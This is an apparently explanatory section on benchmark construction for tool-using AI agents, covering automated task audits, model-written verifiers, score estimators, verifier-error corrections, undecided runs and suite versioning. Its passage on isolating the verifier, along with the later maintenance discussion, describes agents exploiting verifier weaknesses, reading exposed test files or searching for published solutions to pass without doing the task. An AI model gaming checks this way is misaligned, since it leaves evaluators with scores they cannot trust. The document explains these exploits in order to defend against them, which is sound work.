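An audit like this needs detailed records. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 false rejections instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. For tool-use tasks, the equivalent records are the full tool results and the final database.

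### Automated audits

Reading every task by hand takes too long for most suites. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, instead used Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that can open a benchmark's files and run commands. It checks each task's instructions, environment and evaluation for faults, and must cite the file that supports each finding. It rates faults that make a task unsolvable as major.

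The agent audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. In the 23 benchmarks for agents and tool use, the share was 20.6%.

These figures depend on the audit's precision (the share of its findings that are real) and its recall (the share of real faults it finds). Wang and colleagues measured both on three benchmarks where other people had already listed faults, using the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6. The first figure in each cell counts only full matches, and the figure in brackets also counts partial ones.

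| Benchmark | Known faults | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% (81.0%) | 58.3% (70.8%) |
| BixBench | 24 | 62.5% (79.2%) | 50.0% (71.4%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% (91.7%) | 40.7% (51.9%) |

The faults in Terminal-Bench 2 are the strongest test, because its maintainers had found and fixed them without seeing the audit. The precision figures are probably too low, since a real fault that is missing from the list of known faults counts as a false alarm. When people directly checked 56 findings of major faults in 12 well-known benchmarks, they confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly.

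If the 73% applied everywhere, the share of tasks with a major fault would fall from 25.7% to about 19%, although faults that the audit missed would raise it. An automated audit is therefore a good way to choose which tasks a person should inspect, but an author should not delete tasks based on the audit alone.

The audit works better when the agent can also read records of past runs. On average across eight benchmarks, an agent that read only the task files reported just over half of the major faults found by one that also had run records. Authors should repeat the audit after the first trial runs.

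### Verifiers written by language models

A language model can also write the verifier. In Veritas, a coding agent receives the task and the initial environment, but no reference solution, and writes a verification program before any agent attempts the task. Zhang and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with the official ones on runs that had passed their gates. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and counted a missing verdict as wrong.

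With the model GLM-5.2, Veritas reached a kappa of 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The best ordinary coding agents with the same model reached 0.73, 0.69 and 0.39. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

Generated verifiers usually err by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of the no-ops and 89% of the damaged results that the official tests also reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

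A model that writes a verifier often has to guess details that the task leaves open. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to use her full free baggage allowance. The official policy gives her one free bag, but the agent writing the verifier could not see it. An ordinary Claude Code agent assumed she got none, so its verifier rejected a correct booking. When given Veritas's library of domain rules, the same agent wrote a verifier that accepted the booking.

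Every added check could reject correct work, so Veritas includes instructions to test outcomes rather than details and to make each check as loose as possible. When Zhang and colleagues removed the set of principles containing these instructions, the agent wrote more checks and kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

Official verifiers in the same study tended to make the opposite mistake and were too lenient. This is probably because the people who write them usually have a reference solution. If a check is too strict, the reference may fail and the writer will notice, but a missing check causes no visible problem. The difference also depends on what the auditors test. Most of Zhang and colleagues' controls were incomplete or damaged solutions, which are good at revealing leniency. In ReviveBench, the researchers mainly investigated surprising failures, and most of the verifier defects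 caused correct work to be rejected.

An author who uses a generated verifier should run it first on the reference solution and then on equivalent solutions, which will expose many of the guesses built into it. A generated verifier can also help check an existing one if a person inspects the runs on which the two give different results.

### Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach

Agents can score highly by exploiting weaknesses in a verifier without doing the task. Better checks prevent some of this, but the benchmark's author also has to protect the verifier itself.

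Isolation means that the agent works in one environment and the verifier in another. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has used separate containers, which are isolated workspaces with their own files. After a run, the harness copies the agent's output files, logs them and puts them in the verifier's container. The developers can use the stored files to regrade old runs after they fix a verifier. FrontierPhysics similarly copies the agent's files and trajectory to a second sandbox for the judge.

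The reference solution, expected values and grading code also have to stay out of the agent's environment during the run, as they do in Claw-Eval. SWE-Lancer failed this item on the checklist because agents could access its test files.

Hiding files does not help if the answers are on the public internet. Terminal-Bench allows internet access because its developers think that agents show their abilities best with all their tools. The developers instruct agents not to look for solutions to specific tasks, and found this surprisingly effective. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires anyone who submits results for version 2.0 to include the trajectory of every passing run, and a run that exploits a loophole scores zero.

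Finally, the verifier should run outside the agent's environment and collect its own evidence. For O-17, it should read the shop's database through a connection the agent cannot use, not rely on a status file the agent can edit. If the task requires running code that the agent wrote, the harness can run it in a fresh container that does not hold the answers and compare the output with them outside that container.

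Isolation does not correct a lenient check. If the verifier accepts 55 dollars for the headphones, it will still accept that amount when it runs in a separate container. The author should therefore run the reference solution, the no-op and the near-misses through the complete isolated system. This also tests the copying step, since a reference solution that passes inside the agent's environment but fails outside it may have lost a file during copying.

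## From verdicts to scores, and keeping the suite correct

Suppose an agent attempts the O-17 return eight times and the verifier passes six of the runs. Its success rate is 75%, but a user may want to know pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Let n be the number of runs on a task and c the number of successes, with k no larger than n. The standard estimators count groups of k runs:

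pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Eight runs contain C(8, 3) = 56 groups of three. Only two runs failed, so every group includes at least one success and pass@3 is 1. The six successful runs form C(6, 3) = 20 groups, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36.

An agent with an estimate of 1 can still fail three times in a row. If its true success rate is 75%, that happens in 0.25³ ≈ 1.6% of cases. A common shortcut for pass^3 is to cube the observed rate, which gives 0.42 here, but this overestimates pass^3 on average, unlike the counting estimator.

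pass^k suits most tool use, because a shop needs every return to be right. pass@k is appropriate when someone can make several attempts and keep the best, as with a draft program. An agent cannot refund a customer three times and keep the best refund. A benchmark author can still use pass@k to see whether a task is solvable at all.

Pass^k for a whole suite is the average of each task's pass^k. Raising the average success rate to the power k usually gives a much lower figure. GPT-4o's average success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 61%, which gives about 2% when raised to the eighth power, but its actual pass^8 was about 25%. The agent must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

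### Why repeated runs do not add tasks

When success depends this much on the task, a suite's precision depends mainly on the number of tasks. Let ȳᵢ be the share of runs that pass on task i, and ȳ the average over m tasks. The standard error clustered by task is

SE = √[ Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (m(m − 1)) ],

and a 95% confidence interval is roughly ȳ ± 1.96 SE, or somewhat wider if there are few tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks eight times each. It passes every run on 30 tasks and no run on the other 20, so it scores 60%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a confidence interval of ±4.8 percentage points. Clustering by task gives ±13.7 points, because seven of the eight runs on each task added no information. If the agent instead had a 60% chance of passing each run on every task, the two intervals would be about equal. Real agents fall between these two cases. *evalci* (2026), which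 presents a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as unclustered ones.

Sometimes a cluster should include more than one task. Ten versions of O-17 with different prices all test the same policy, so an author should treat them as one cluster. *AGENTEVAL* (Ruiqi Gao, 2026) makes the same point about a study of 192 retail runs from only 16 combinations of customer and order. Repeating a run, rewording a request or trying another model on the same order does not create an independent task.

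*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measures how similarly six models behave when they repeat the same task. Each model attempted 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs, a large number that can easily obscure how few tasks were tested. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87, but the arguments only 0.69. Argument similarity was 0.52 on ambiguous requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 on the others.

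The study reports a p-value of 0.001 for that last difference. But its 240 runs on ambiguous requests cover only four tasks, so one odd task could explain much of the difference. The paper acknowledges that a statistical model accounting for shared tasks would have been more appropriate.

The study also found that models succeeded more often when they used similar tool sequences each time (90.2%, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more). This is partly because the study counted a run as correct only if it called all the necessary tools. Difficult tasks may also cause both variation and failure. Consistent behaviour is therefore no substitute for pass^k, since an agent can make the same mistake every time, such as omitting the 10% deduction.

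### Reporting categories and tiers

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of task. Suppose two agents attempt a suite with 20 tasks of each kind:

| Kind | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 19 | 16 |
| Compound | 17 | 14 |
| Partial | 6 | 15 |
| Adversarial | 14 | 13 |
| Cross-system | 14 | 12 |
| All 100 | 70 | 70 |

Both agents score 70%, but Agent A would be a poor choice for a shop whose customers often ask for things the policy forbids. With 20 tasks, a category score of 70% has an interval of about ±20 points. The 45-point difference on partial tasks is probably real, but the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. A benchmark that will report category scores therefore needs enough tasks in each category, and running each task more times will not make up for having too few.

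To compare two agents, the author should subtract their success rates task by task and apply the clustered formula to the differences. This usually gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate scores, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents.

Even so, many published rankings separate agents that the data can't distinguish. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, group agents into tiers, going down the ranking and starting a new tier when an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader, after adjusting for the number of comparisons. In September 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, were within 3.6 points of each other and formed a single tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the test had an 80% chance of detecting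 a difference of about 6.3 points. Publishing tiers would stop readers from treating first and fifth place as meaningfully different.

Adding tasks helps only if the tasks are the main source of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular harness). It was 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, because some models do better with one harness and some with another.

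Let σ²_M be the variance between models and σ²_MA the variance from how well each model suits each harness. With unlimited tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / h).

If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.80 with four. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, adding any number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. An author who wants to rank models should test several harnesses, while a company choosing a product can test the complete system it would buy.

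### Correcting for verifier errors

Even with many tasks and harnesses, a score is biased if the verifier makes mistakes. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of correct runs that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong runs that it accepts. The observed rate is

q = ap + b(1 − p).

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct runs and 10% of wrong ones. An agent with a true rate of 80% then scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78%. One with a true rate of 20% scores 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 27%. The errors flatter the weak agent and shrink a 60-point difference to 51 points. Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

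p = (q − b) / (a − b).

It recovers the true rates here, since 0.68/0.85 = 80% and 0.17/0.85 = 20%.

The correction needs good estimates of a and b, which have to come from people checking a random sample of real runs. Near-misses and other artificial controls can show that a verifier has a fault, but not how often real agents trigger it. If people check 50 wrong runs and find that the verifier accepted five, b is about 10%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 22%. For the agent that scored 27%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 7% to 26%, even if a is known exactly. If a and b are close together, small errors in either produce large errors in p, and if they are equal, the formula divides by zero. It can also return a negative rate when an agent scores below b.

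The failure is more serious when the verifier's error rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of runs, but the second often uses unusual methods, so the verifier accepts only 85% of its correct runs. The first scores 78% and the second 70%. If the author corrects both scores with the first agent's error rates, they become 80% and 70.6%, so the false difference grows from 8 points to 9.4.

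Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, proves the general result that reusing one agent's error rates for another removes the shrinkage but divides the distortion from their different error rates by a − b, which makes it larger. Li tested this with model judges on 20 pairs of successive agent versions and 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, using the benchmark's tests as the reference. Applying the old version's error rates to the new one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase came from noise in the estimated rates, but the judges' errors also changed with the agent. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches when the agent was more capable.

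Verifiers that run programs have the same problem. Dong, Zhan and Hu looked at 30 SWE-bench Verified agents whose passing patches had been through stricter tests. Depending on the agent, between 10.8% and 23.2% of those patches failed the stricter tests. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

For a close comparison, Jiapeng Li recommends that people check a sample of both agents' current runs on the same tasks. If they find a fault in a verifier program, the author should fix it and regrade the stored runs, because a statistical correction adjusts the average but leaves the wrong verdicts in place.

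### Undecided runs

Some runs lack the evidence needed to judge them as a pass or a fail, for example because the harness failed to save the final database. Marking them as failures penalizes the agent for a fault in the benchmark, and leaving them out can inflate its score. A third verdict, "unknown", avoids both problems. Under the rule in *AGENTEVAL*, a run passes only if the evidence shows that every requirement was met, fails if the evidence shows any violation, and is otherwise unknown. If the database shows a refund for the final-sale shirt, the O-17 run fails even if the agent's closing message is missing.

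As before, when P of N runs pass and U are unknown, the range is P/N to (P + U)/N. Ruiqi Gao reports 23 passes, two failures and five unknowns in 30 completed runs, a range of 76.7% to 93.3%. Dropping the unknowns would give 23/25 = 92%, close to the top of that range. In the five unknown runs, the agent had asked a necessary question and received no trusted answer, so the correct outcome was undefined. Gao therefore warns that the range in this case reflects only the label counts and does not bound a true success rate.

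Gao separately lists two further runs that stopped early after the agent reused a request label with different contents. Counting them as unknown would widen the range to 72–94% (23/32 to 30/32). An author should decide how to treat such runs before seeing the results.

Gao also tested how checkers handle missing evidence by withholding the fields needed to check a return from copies of 192 retail runs. The ordinary checker marked every copy as failed, although agents had completed the return in 187 of the original runs. A version of the checker that first checked whether the evidence was complete marked every copy as unknown.

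The audit by Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, applied the three verdicts to stored runs from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Published method's score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
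| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

AndroidWorld, which tests agents on phone apps, often lacked a record of the phone's final state, so its score could be almost anything in a 50-point range. τ³-bench's score is above the entire range its records support, because those records contradicted some of its verdicts. AppWorld's records fully support its score under its own definition of success, but the audit also found gaps in what that definition checks.

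A score should always appear with the share of tests that were decided. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops work for AI agents, describes one assessment that could decide 15% of its tests and another that could decide 90%. Half of the decided tests passed in both, but depending on the undecided tests, the score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 in the first and from 45 to 55 in the second. The benchmark withholds a shop's rank when too few tests are decided.

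These ranges account only for missing evidence. To include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, an author can calculate a clustered interval for each end of the range, then report the lowest and highest values across the two intervals.

### Repairing a published suite

Faults remain after publication, even in well-built suites. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 "carefully curated" tasks, each with a human-written solution. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of those tasks. In nine tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as software that the task downloads. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task required a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system,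 Spark SQL.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points. The repaired tasks make up 31% of the suite, so an agent that gained 12 points must have improved by about 38 points on those tasks, if its other results stayed the same. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. The faults had therefore distorted estimated success rates much more than comparisons between agents. But Chen's replay of τ-bench runs did change which agent came first, and a high correlation across 19 agents can also hide changes in order among closely ranked agents.

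Faulty tasks also waste money. On the 28 repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens agents used in failed attempts went into work that proved solvable in version 2.1.

τ-bench needed even more repairs. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed it, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with new tasks and corrections to old ones. Sierra's code repository for the benchmark lists more than 75 task fixes in the airline, retail and banking domains. They remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, replace impossible conditions, and say what the customer should do if a first choice is unavailable. Many came from outside Sierra, especially from an Amazon team. In related work, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had examined where τ-bench runs go wrong. Each extra departure from the successful course in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by up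 to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A wrong action in the answer key is similarly damaging, because it makes the verifier fail agents that act correctly.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed faulty tasks instead. According to its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults. The leaderboard reports the other 26 as a separate benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Removing tasks is quicker than repairing them, but going from 50 tasks to 26 widens the confidence interval by about 39%. It may also remove the most complicated tasks, since those are where authors are most likely to make mistakes.

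A suite needs upkeep even if nothing in it changes. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, point out that stronger agents can exploit flaws that were harmless when the benchmark was new. They review passing runs for unearned success, trace each confirmed exploit to the part of the task that allowed it, and repair that part. They then rerun the agent on the task and review the new passes the same way. Benchmark authors should repeat such a review for each new generation of models.

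### Versions, retired tasks and held-back tasks

Repairs to a benchmark make old and new scores hard to compare unless people report the benchmark version with each result. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined 57 documents in which AI companies reported results for their leading models. Only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same company's previous leading model, meaning that the benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness all matched.

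Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers that show what to do with old results. The examples from the shop show how the same rule would apply to O-17:

| Part of the number that rises | What changed | Old results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Anything that affects the agent, such as tasks, tools, data or time limits | Run the agents again | The policy now says that the deduction applies to each opened item |
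| Second | The verifier | Regrade the stored runs | The verifier now accepts separate refunds of 54 and 15 dollars |
| Third | Documentation and other details that affect neither | Keep them | The author corrects a spelling mistake in the notes for users |

Time limits belong in the first row because they can change scores substantially. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving OpenAI models from one harness to another cut accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger time budget closed the gap. Old runs can be regraded only if the stored evidence covers the new check. If the author adds a check on the stock list but the old runs saved only the order database, the author has to rerun the agents or mark the old verdicts as unknown.

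Tasks that every agent passes no longer help to compare agents. Terminal-Bench retires a task when every model in the latest generation of each family solves it five times out of five. This rule is reasonably strict. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass five times in a row 59% of the time, but six such models would all do so only 4% of the time. Version 4.0 removed two tasks under this rule and six others because models refused them, their solutions had become public, or they had unresolved technical faults.

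Retiring easy tasks lowers scores. An agent that passes 60 of 100 tasks scores 60%, but if the author retires ten tasks that the agent always passes, it scores 50 out of 90, or 56%. The drop doesn't mean the agent got worse, so retiring tasks requires a new first number in the suite's version. Retired tasks are still useful as a separate baseline because a later model may fail one of them.

When a whole suite becomes too easy, its developers usually write a harder one. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where they scored 33.8% and 21.1%. Dong, Zhan and Hu argue that graded scores, such as how fast a program runs, would often be better than a higher bar for passing. But they found no task in a sample of 20 from τ²-bench whose verifier compares a measured quantity with a threshold. Graded scores are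 less useful for tool use, where an outcome such as a refund is either right or wrong. Token use can still distinguish agents with similar scores. Among six top agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose scores were not statistically distinguishable, the median number of tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3.

An author also has to decide which tasks to publish. Publishing them all lets outsiders find faults, as they did in τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, but models may then learn the answers in training. Keeping them all private, as E-Bench's developers do, prevents outside checks. As a compromise, the author can publish one set of tasks with its verifiers and hold back a second set of the same kinds and difficulty. A few outside auditors can inspect the held-back tasks, and the author can publish those tasks after replacing them with new ones.

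The author can then look for agents that score unusually higher on the public set than on the held-back set. With 100 tasks in each set and scores near 70%, chance can produce a gap of about 13 points, so only a larger gap is evidence of memorised answers. The author should also compare the gap with those of other agents, because the held-back tasks may be harder.
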